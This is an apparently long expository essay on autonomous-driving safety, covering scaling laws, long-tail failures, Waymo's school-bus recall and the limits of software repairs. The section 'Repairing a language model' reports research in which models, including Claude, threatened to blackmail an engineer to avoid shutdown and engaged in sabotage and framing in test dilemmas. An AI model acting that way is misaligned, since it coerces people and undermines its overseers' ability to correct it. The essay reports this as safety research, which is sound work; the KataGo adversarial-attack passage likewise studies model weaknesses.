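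Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) obtained a more encouraging result with far more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, they trained 84 models on recordings from 447,000 hours of human driving, increasing network size, data and computing power together. Prediction error and the number of simulated scenarios in which the car failed both fell roughly as a power law in computing power. Both curves fitted the results better when they included a minimum above zero, but the researchers can't tell whether this minimum reflects real unpredictability or limits such as the size of the dataset and the simplified inputs.

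These results are the best evidence that scale improves driving and not just prediction. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) says they suggest that more data and computing power can improve driving in the real world. But the evidence comes from simulation, and the study counts a scenario as failed if the car collides or if it makes much more or much less progress than a human driver. A drop in failures could therefore come mainly from fewer cars falling far behind the human driver. The researchers chose interesting and diverse test scenarios, which are harder than ordinary traffic, but they give no separate failure rates for rare, dangerous situations. The models also received the positions and movements of nearby road users instead of camera images, so scaling them can't correct a detector that mistakes a mural for a bus.

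*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) shows that adding data can bring little improvement. Increasing the training data for a small version of its driving model from 500,000 to 2 million video segments reduced the error from 0.880 to 0.874 metres, or 0.7%. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model trained on each segment fewer times, and longer training might have reduced the error further.

### Why rare cases lag behind

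Frequent situations dominate both the training objective and the average error. If a driving model always fails at something that appears in one scene in a million, a complete fix lowers its overall failure rate by only one in a million.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how performance on a concept depends on its frequency in training in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They examined 34 models that either match pictures with text or generate pictures from text, and counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of fish or aircraft, occurred in the training collections. Each time a concept's frequency was multiplied by the same factor, performance rose by the same amount. For instance, if 1,000 pictures of mobility scooters gave 40% accuracy and 10,000 gave 50%, reaching 60% would take 100,000. This pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training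 images most similar to the test images, and when they used entirely synthetic training data. Most concepts were rare in every collection.

The comparison is between concepts, so the pattern could arise partly because rare things are also harder to recognise. The models are several generations old. Later driving research nevertheless supports the idea that developers should look at the number of relevant examples instead of the size of the whole dataset.

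### More of the same, or more of what is rare

If developers collect ten times as much data from the same streets, they get about ten times as many examples of each situation. Twenty recordings of wheelchair users become 200, and 20 million recordings of ordinary pedestrians become 200 million. The extra data mainly reduces errors in situations that already appear fairly often. It will also include some situations that the smaller collection missed, but the missing-mass formula applies to recordings as well as to failures, so with a heavy tail, many situations will still be missing.

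Targeted collection needs much less data to reduce a known weakness. Zheng and colleagues picked two of their 23 types of driving scenario, both of which the model handled badly, and added examples of them while keeping the total amount of data constant. Raising the number of demonstrations of a kind of lane change from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the open-loop error by a third. For joining a main road from a side road, an increase from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by about a quarter.

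On the overall curve, which has an exponent of 0.188, cutting the error by a third takes about eight times as much data of every kind, or roughly 15 million demonstrations on top of the 2 million in this experiment. The lane-change scenario needed only about 17,000. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the overall curve averages over all scenarios and these two scenarios had room to improve. Zheng and colleagues do not report whether the model got worse in the scenarios whose examples they replaced.

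Developers can use small experiments to decide what to collect. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided driving clips into groups, for example by city, and trained pilot models to see how quickly each group improved a combined driving score. They described the gain from adding n clips from a group as

gain(n) = A · (1 − e^(−n/τ))

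A is the most the group can contribute, and τ sets how quickly the benefit of adding clips runs out. The group delivers 63% of A after τ clips and 95% after 3τ. The program repeatedly takes the next clip from whichever group is expected to give the largest improvement. It needed up to 82% less additional data than simpler methods, and a model trained on its selection matched one trained on the full collection with 42% fewer clips.

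Recordings from Pittsburgh's curving suburban roads and from dense traffic in Las Vegas improved different parts of the score, so the mixture matters. The method still works only if the score reflects the weakness. If no test clip contains a flooded road, recordings of floods will seem to add nothing, and the program will leave them out.

### Synthetic data

When recordings are too scarce, developers can generate additional scenes. *FPD-Drive* (2026), a driving model, had about 240,000 scenes from existing datasets, but too few included turns. Its developers used a video generator, guided by road maps, object positions and written prompts, to produce 158,800 more scenes, of which 157,000 involved left or right turns. A vision-language model, which interprets both pictures and text, screened the videos before training.

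Synthetic data can reduce failures that come from too little variation in a known situation. From a few real recordings of a fallen motorcyclist, a generator can produce scenes with different light, weather and body positions. It can also make a network less reliant on a known shortcut, such as using crossings to recognise pedestrians, by showing pedestrians away from crossings as often as on them. But someone has to specify the right variations, and generated videos, like simulated streets, may lack features that the network relies on in real images. A generator trained mostly on ordinary roads could also be least accurate for the rare objects that developers most need. Testing the network on real recordings of the same situation that were not used in training would show whether the synthetic scenes had helped.

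### New places and the harm they can do

Data from new places can reduce failures caused by local habits and appearances, such as different road markings or a kind of vehicle missing from the old data. Naumann and colleagues trained and tested their model in separate areas, so its open-loop gains show that experience from some places carries over to others. But those gains are averages, which makes it harder to judge how well that experience carries over to one unfamiliar city.

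Training data from additional places can also make a model worse, as Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found with chest X-rays in *When More is Less*. They trained disease detectors on scans from one hospital, then added scans from a second hospital and tested both versions on scans from both hospitals. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Because the added scans came from one of the test hospitals, an improvement should have been especially likely.

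Worst-group accuracy nevertheless fell in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diseases (43%). When the researchers kept the total number of training scans the same, it fell in 51%. The hospitals had different rates of disease (6.8% of the scans in one collection showed pneumonia, against 1.3% in another), so in the combined data, the hospital was a clue to the diagnosis. A detector that uses this clue becomes better at recognising sick patients where the disease is common and healthy ones where it is rare, but worse with everyone else. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 cases.

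The harm depended on the disease. Extra data almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is harder to see. Removing scans until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often helped. Many of these detectors were poor to begin with (the median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%), so the percentages may not apply to stronger systems. *The Data Addition Dilemma* later found that combining dissimilar medical sources can lower overall accuracy too, and described a trade-off between the benefits of more data and the harm from mixing sources.

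The same thing could happen in a fleet of cars. If a company adds recordings from a city with few cyclists, where its cars use a different camera, the network can learn that pictures from this camera seldom contain a cyclist. The new data would then improve average performance but make the cars more dangerous for cyclists in that city. Developers can check for this by measuring performance separately for each combination of place and road user.

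### Mobileye's case against plain scaling

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Driving The Long Tail* that collecting more data in general is far too slow a way to make driving safe. They lead Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and their post presents the company's own tool, Meteor, as the solution. They have a commercial interest in this argument, but readers can check much of it.

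Researchers have measured scaling exponents of 0.1 or less in language models. At an exponent of 0.1, reducing the error from one in 100 to one in a million would take about 10⁴⁰ times as much data and as many parameters.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, offer a mathematical explanation for such small exponents. Suppose a rare situation makes up a share p of the training examples. In T training steps it appears about pT times, and each time it pushes the network's weights in a useful direction, so the useful signal grows as pT. Most other examples are ordinary scenes in which a driver could have done either of two things, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The recording shows only one choice, so these examples push the weights about at random. In a network with d inputs, the random pushes accumulate as √(T/d), and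 the ratio of signal to noise is

pT / √(T/d) = p · √(Td)

The network learns the rare situation reliably only when this ratio reaches about one, which requires

T ≈ 1 / (d · p²)

A situation that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much training. If the frequency of the i-th most common situation is proportional to i^(−β), the overall error falls as a power law with exponent (β − 1)/(2β). For β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.1.

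The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua only conjecture that deep networks do even worse, and they chose the value 1.25 without measuring it on roads. The exponents measured for driving models are also higher than 0.1. Even without a floor, the same improvement would take about 10²¹ times as much data at the 0.188 that Zheng and colleagues found, and 10 billion times as much at 0.4. So 10⁴⁰ is a poor forecast for driving, but the practical conclusion holds even with much higher exponents. A greater uncertainty is that none of these curves measures crashes, and halving the error in a predicted path might prevent most collisions or hardly any.

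Mobileye instead searches for failures automatically and concentrates training on them. Its Meteor tool starts from a failure and proposes a cause in words. In one of the company's examples, a pedestrian detector seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs. Meteor then searches millions of hours of indexed video with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and runs the detector on the results. If the detector does much worse than average on these clips, Meteor accepts the explanation and uses them for training. Another tool, Genario, generates synthetic variations. A tool of this kind might well have found a detector that loses people behind bicycles.

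In mathematical terms, the training objective becomes

min over models, max over scenarios s: E[loss in s]

Training improves the model's performance in its worst scenario rather than its average performance. Averaging within each scenario keeps a single mislabelled picture from misdirecting the training, but the objective doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs. If the loss counted only failures, training would focus first on the shuttle's mural, although it contributes the least to the total risk. Developers would have to weight the loss by frequency and harm to target that risk.

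Meteor can also handle only scenarios it can describe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible failure as one the program can name, but Ilyas and colleagues found predictive patterns that people cannot see or name. Failures caused by such a pattern could look like unrelated accidents. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that the tool does not target "black swan" events, meaning combinations too unusual to recur. If Koopman is right about the heavy tail, such events could account for much of the remaining risk.

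Mobileye says it receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, but none of its three posts reports how much Meteor reduced any failure rate. To test its claim that the long tail can be listed, the company could publish how many of the failure types it finds have appeared only once.

### Whether scale produces general competence

Supporters of scaling can reply that a model does not need examples of every rare situation. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still steers round it, by combining what they know about obstacles and about driving fast. If a large enough model combines what it has learned in the same way, one improvement could remove thousands of failure types, and the number of types would matter much less.

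The most direct evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who left two types of scenario out of training: steering round an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn at a junction. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model did worse on these than on similar scenarios it had trained on. With 2 million, the difference was much smaller, and the model handled the highway obstacle better than the comparable familiar scenarios. It had apparently combined what it learned from driving fast and from steering round obstacles at low speed.

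Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) supports the same view from practice. The company has replaced many specialised programs with fewer, larger models, and says this lets it benefit from scaling laws. It also uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for situations far outside the ordinary driving data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. General knowledge from text and pictures can fill gaps that no collection of driving recordings would. *DriveVLA-W0* argues that the training objective also matters, and that a model gains more from additional data if it also learns to predict how the scene will develop.

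This is a serious objection to the idea that each repair fixes only one gap. But the evidence is strongest for new combinations of familiar parts, and Zheng and colleagues measured only open-loop error on two of them. Waymo also does not rely on general competence alone. It describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control and uses a separate system to check every path its driving software proposes. It says it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road", and it searches its driving records for weaknesses to retrain on. Even with 200 million driverless miles and very large models, Waymo still does much of what Mobileye recommends.

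### How much of the gap data can close

More data shrinks the domain gap fastest where developers can name a condition and get more examples of it. The targeted experiments by Zheng and colleagues correspond to exponents of roughly 0.2 to 0.27, counting only the relevant examples. If the shuttle's failure rate with people pushing bicycles followed the same curve, which nobody has shown, lowering it from 4% to 1% would take between 170 and 900 times as many examples. If the training set started with 100, the developers would need 17,000 to 90,000. That is a lot for one condition, but it's feasible with a fleet or a good generator, and far less work than multiplying the whole dataset by the same factor.

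For common conditions, each halving of the error above the floor takes between 6 and 40 times as much data, based on measured exponents of about 0.2 to 0.4. Performance on new combinations of familiar things can improve as well, but nobody has yet measured the rate well.

More data of the same kind does little to help with objects that no one has recorded, or with a misleading correlation that holds throughout the dataset. It also does not lower the error floor. For example, if a camera cannot distinguish a shallow puddle from deep water, more pictures from that camera will not help, and the car needs another sensor or a rule that makes it stop.

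## What happens when a discovered failure is repaired

Koopman's limit on what repeatedly driving, failing and fixing can achieve assumes that each repair removes exactly one type of surprise. A real repair may remove many related types, but it may also introduce new failures or stop working while the system is in use.

### Four results of a repair

Suppose the shuttle brakes late for a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, and its developers add recordings of the scene to the training data and retrain the detector. If the shuttle now brakes in time for that woman on that street but still brakes late for a man pushing a bicycle in the rain, the developers have fixed only the *instance*. If it brakes in time for anyone pushing a bicycle, they have fixed the whole *failure type*. If it passes every test at the depot but brakes late for the same woman a week later, the repair did not hold,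 perhaps because the developers misread the cause. Retraining may also cause a *regression*, meaning that the detector becomes worse at something it used to do well, such as spotting children at daytime crossings.

Several of these results can occur together, and one formula covers them:

change in risk = n − g · r

Here r is the risk from the whole failure type before the repair, g is the share of that risk the repair removes, and n is the new risk the change introduces. The value of g is close to 0 if the repair fixes a single instance and 1 if it fixes the whole type. In the earlier example of retraining the shuttle, r was 200, g was 0.75 and n was 100, so the risk fell by only 50.

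Developers need fresh examples of the same type to estimate g, and tests of everything else to estimate n.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the side of the bus) is out, and they must wait until the bus moves again. Many other states have similar laws. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

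Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on to clear the path. These features had not caused this behaviour before that release, so it was a regression. A test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would not have detected it.

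Waymo's past mileage could not have revealed the fault either, because the company's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, a month before the release. The new behaviour was also too rare for a short road trial to find reliably. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, or some 18 million in the nine weeks before Waymo finished repairing the fault, and Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations linked to it, or one per 1.5 million miles. To be 95% confident that a new release has a lower rate, Waymo would have to drive it for 4.5 million miles without a case, which would take the whole fleet more than two weeks. The fault's true rate was probably higher, since many passes never lead to a citation.

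Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Engineers traced the behaviour in October and changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. Waymo validated the change and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally classified the repair as a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions.

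The passes continued. In a letter of 20 November in NHTSA's investigation file, the Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, reported 19 passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. It wrote that five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

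That excuse does not apply to the later cases. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for four hours of tests with two of the company's cars. The district's transportation director said two or three more violations followed, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. (Education Week (2026) gives 23.) The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-run hours, but Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

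On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

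### Why a majority is not a rate

NHTSA's statement does not prove that the repair failed, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, and the following year included about 35 weeks of school. If cars had passed 20 buses before the repair and 25 after it, most of the passes would have come after the repair, but the weekly average would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.7.

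Waymo's reply makes the November repair look worse than this. If its cars stopped passing buses in March, all the later incidents happened in about 14 weeks of school, between mid-November and some point in March. For most of the incidents to have happened in those weeks, the weekly number must have stayed above 9/14 (64%) of its earlier level, so the November repair prevented at most a little over a third of the passes. The estimate is rough, because cars can pass a bus without getting a citation, a growing fleet meets more buses, and people report more incidents once a problem is in the news.

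The Austin figures fit this estimate. The district counted five more passes between 20 November and mid-January, about five weeks of school excluding holidays. The rate fell from 1.5 passes a week to one. Even this drop could be due to chance, since at the old rate five or fewer passes would occur in five weeks about a quarter of the time.

A proper rate would divide the number of illegal passes by the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. Without the number of encounters, comparisons with human drivers are also unreliable. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman divides Austin's 24 violations by Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars there, which gives 12 per 100 cars, and estimates that only about 1% of human drivers are caught passing a bus. But a robotaxi can drive for most of the day, so it probably meets far more buses than a private car does.

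Later changes may have worked much better than the November one. Over the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November 2026, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 passes at the old rate. If it recorded none, the rate there is below 0.15 a week with 95% confidence, a tenth of what it was. This assumes that the district kept issuing citations and that Waymo's cars kept driving near buses at school times. Waymo's statement also doesn't specify whether any improvement came from better software, better remote help or routes that avoid buses.

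### Several faults behind one behaviour

Waymo's recall notice describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off too early. Some videos in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* fit that description. In others, the car drove past the bus's first stop arm, stopped abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm. Koopman adds that many of the cars never visibly slowed, so the official cause cannot explain those cases.

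A car that does not slow at all may have failed to recognise the signals, and changing the priority of two driving rules would not fix such a fault in perception. Waymo seems to have considered this possibility, because in January it told The Independent that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions".

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a human error contributed to the pass on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. Because the Waymo car had stopped and its software had requested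 help, no improvement to the priority rule could have prevented this pass, though better perception might have by making the question unnecessary.

A count of passes combines all these cases. But if a failure type is whatever one repair can remove, the passes may belong to at least three types: the software sets off too early, the detector misses the signals, or a remote worker gives the wrong answer. Waymo may have fixed the early starts completely in November and still had the other two problems, or the early starts may have continued. The investigators' account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

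The case is a better example of a domain gap than the Tempe crash, because stopped school buses are an ordinary part of city driving and the cars repeatedly handled them badly. Koopman argues that Waymo should have moved them outside the specified domain until it had a working repair. School buses are easier to predict than floods because they run to a timetable, and the district publishes its stops and has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Still, an exclusion during the hours the district asked for, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, would have restricted service for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Avoiding only the streets with a scheduled stop would have restricted service less.

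### Construction zones

How one interprets Waymo's 2026 freeway recall also depends on how broadly one defines a failure. The company's notice to NHTSA lists six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction in a different way, by driving between the cones that marked a closed lane.

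Whether the failure recurred after the first repair depends on how it is defined. The notice lists no further cases of cars driving past a ramp-closure sign, but cars entered a construction zone at speed again within a month. The June update was broader. It made cars slow down wherever they might be in a construction zone, which reduces the likely harm however they got there. Cars still entered more construction zones in the autumn.

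### Repairing a Go program

Road records leave g uncertain because nobody controls which situations the cars encounter. Researchers can measure g more directly by repairing a known failure and then searching for new versions of that failure.

In the board game Go, players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo then fails to detect that the attacker is about to capture the ring. Amateurs can beat the attacker, yet it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of no one who had exploited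 this weakness before.

The trick is easy to explain to a beginner, so the weakness it exploits ought to be easy to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by playing each defended program against earlier attackers, then training new attackers to beat it.

| Defence | Games won by earlier attackers | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
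|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-written ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | under 5% | 90% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

Thinking time differed between these matches, so the rows are not directly comparable. Within each row, the defended program almost always beat the old attackers but usually lost to the new one.

KataGo's developer created the first defence by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contained rings. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the original attacker with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another attacker beat a December 2023 version in 91% of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer added positions from the new attacks to the practice games, but the researchers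 found another ring attack. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version examined 65,536 positions before each move.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games when it had enough time to compute its moves. After nine rounds, it still lost to new ring attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately. The language models in *Humanity's First Exam* behaved similarly when they failed one version of a question but answered the other three correctly.

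For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which may judge a group's safety from small areas of the board and so miss the danger to a large ring. They replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, but the new program also lost to ring attacks. They suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

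The defences did make attacks require more resources, and some attacks worked only against a program that was playing quickly. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096.

These results support the claim that a repair fixes only one failure, but the attackers chose the situation in every game. They could therefore make KataGo constantly face a position that ordinary opponents almost never create. In the risk sum, they raised p from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Pedestrians do not search for a shuttle's weaknesses, so a failure that survives a repair may remain very rare on the road. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as repairing the program. They suggest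 that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

A 92% loss rate against a new attacker is therefore weak evidence about a repaired shuttle's accident rate. It is more relevant to systems with hostile users, such as a chatbot that people try to trick. In both cases, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a model has learned the general lesson because it handles the examples.

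### Repairing a language model

A more recent experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, compared repairs that only show a model what to do against repairs that also explain why. In 2025 Anthropic had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some, including Claude, had threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this.

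They think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. In the dilemmas, the model worked as an agent, taking actions such as sending emails. This resembles a domain gap, because Anthropic intended Claude to behave well as an agent but had mostly trained it to behave well in chat.

The obvious repair was to train on more dilemmas like those in the test, so the researchers generated about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation. This training reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of bad behavior from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The repair removed only about a third of the failures, even though the tests closely resembled the training examples.

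The researchers then changed the examples so that the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation. The failure rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. In the formula, g rose from roughly 0.3 to more than 0.9, but only on cases like those in the training set. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits.

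Another repair used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. The assistant faced no temptation and took no action, so these examples looked very different from the test. They reduced failures on the test as much as the largest set of imitation dilemmas did, with about 3 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million. The model also did better on the broader audits. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the failure rate was 19%, barely lower than before the repair.

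In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not have to involve blackmail.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, offer a possible reason why such material helps. They trained models on documents about different written sets of values, then on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could generalise from the same examples to different values, depending on the documents used. Developers therefore cannot tell from a repair's examples alone how far it will generalise.

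Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited set of situations, mostly on small and mid-sized models, and they say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. A narrow repair fully removes a flaw that really is narrow, and they consider direct training sensible for narrow problems such as a particular *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules.

Seven months later, the same company still found this kind of repair difficult. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Teaching the model reasons worked better than the alternatives in the May experiments, but it has not made broad repairs routine.

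### When a repair generalises

A repair is most likely to fix a whole failure type when the fault is in an explicit rule. Engineers can read such a rule and work out which cases it covers. After the Tempe crash, Uber made its software keep an object's history whenever the label changed. That change applies to wheelchairs and scooters as well as bicycles, without needing examples of each. Waymo's change to the priority of two rules should have applied just as broadly to cars that set off too early, but it could not fix faults elsewhere in the system.

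To repair a trained model, developers need examples that either make the cause of the failure no longer useful to the model or teach it something more general. If a pedestrian detector relies on crossing stripes, pictures of varied pedestrians away from crossings can do this, but a thousand recordings of one woman on one street may not. The developers first have to identify the right cause. KataGo's developer knew exactly what the failure looked like and still could not get the network to learn the general idea from examples.

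To measure whether a repair has generalised, developers need cases that they did not use to make it. For the shuttle, they could ask a separate team to stage or collect new scenes with people pushing bicycles, in different weather and on different streets, and compare the failure rates of the old and new versions. If the failure rate falls from 4% to 1% on the original scenes but only to 3% on the new ones, g is about 0.25 instead of 0.75. The same team should also re-test common situations that the repair was not meant to affect.

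How far do repairs need to generalise to overcome a heavy tail? In Koopman's mixed example, after the developers have repaired all the common types of surprise, 100,000 rare types together cause 100 surprises per billion miles. Suppose these rare types belong to equally common families, and one repair fixes a whole family. Suppose also that the developers drive another billion miles and repair every surprise they meet.

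| Types fixed by one repair | Number of families | Miles between surprises afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10.01 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | 220 billion |

Repairs that each remove 100 types improve safety here by only about 10%. The fleet becomes far safer when there are so few families that the developers encounter almost all of them. The table also assumes that no repair causes a regression. If the repairs made over the billion miles introduced new failures that together caused ten surprises per billion miles, the interval in the last row would be about 100 million miles instead of 220 billion.

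## How the remedies can produce false confidence in verification results

Developers judge repairs by their test results, so a weak test can make a weak repair look good. *False confidence* is stronger belief in a safety claim than the evidence supports. A team that believes its shuttle is safe without evidence has false confidence even if the shuttle turns out to be safe. Good evidence makes confidence in a claim reasonable, but the claim can still turn out to be wrong.

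Ryan and McDermid write in their abstract that over-reliance on a human-centred domain "will lead to false confidence", but in the body of the paper they say only that people "may gain a false sense of confidence" from the three remedies. They do not explain how this would happen. It can happen in several ways, some of which have little to do with the written domain.

### Full coverage of an incomplete list

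The simplest way is to test everything on a list that leaves out something important. Imagine that a shuttle's testers list lighting, rain, road type and a dozen other attributes, stage scenes that cover every listed value in realistic proportions, and measure a failure rate of 0.1%. Nobody listed low sun reflected in glass shopfronts. Reflections of this kind occur in 2% of encounters in service, and the detector fails in 30% of those. The true failure rate is

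0.98 · 0.1% + 0.02 · 30% ≈ 0.7%

This is seven times the reported rate, although the testers covered everything on their list. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure look more precise. With 10 failures in 10,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 failures in 100,000 tests, it narrows to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

The mistake comes from staging the scenes from the list. If the testers had instead drawn 10,000 encounters at random from service, about 200 would have included a reflection, and the detector would have failed in about 60 of those. The testers would have measured a failure rate of roughly 0.7%, even without knowing what caused the failures. A random sample can therefore give a sound failure rate without a complete list, but the reliability of a coverage figure depends on the quality of the list.

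Several groups are trying to measure how well a dataset covers the conditions of use. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes OASISS, which the university developed with the self-driving company Wayve. Assessors first check the *completeness* of the training and test data against both the specified domain and the conditions the system is likely to meet. If a car is not designed for snow but will drive in London, where it occasionally snows, its data should include snow. They then check *representativeness*, for example whether the data reflect how rainfall varies over time where the system will be deployed. If the data fall short, developers can argue that the system is safe anyway.

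The snow example shows an advance over checking data against the specification alone, because it includes conditions that the designers excluded but the car will meet. The second check must be quantified, and *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a probabilistic measure. But such a measure can't compare attributes that nobody records, such as reflections in shopfronts.

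In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe describes a way to turn a specification into a set of scenarios, each consisting of the vehicle, other moving objects and an environment, and to link each scenario to the recordings that show it. Engineers can then check whether each scenario has any recordings, whether it has enough, and whether the whole collection is unbiased. An auditor who doubts a claim about night driving can look directly at the night-time recordings.

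Rabe also wants to use these links to shrink datasets without losing performance, by removing recordings that no scenario needs. This could remove useful recordings. Two pictures of a dry street at noon look redundant if the scenario lists only weather, time and road type, but one may be the only picture with a reflection. Removing it would make the detector worse without changing the coverage figure. The trials on public driving datasets that would test whether performance holds are still to come.

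Labelling errors can also mislead testers. If the people who label the test images overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians that the detector misses, the test counts each miss as correct. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies safety analysis to the whole life of a dataset, including annotation.

### Counting neurons instead of conditions

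If the human list is the problem, testers could instead track which parts of the model their tests activate. Testers of ordinary software have long tracked which lines of code their tests run, since a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs. *Neuron coverage*, introduced in 2017, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold.

The analogy between neurons and lines of code is weak, though, because a line of code does the same thing each time it runs, apart from differences in its inputs, while a neuron takes part in processing almost every picture. A neuron that responds to a real bus may also respond to a painted one, so a test on the real bus can mark that neuron as covered without revealing that the detector mistakes the painting for a bus.

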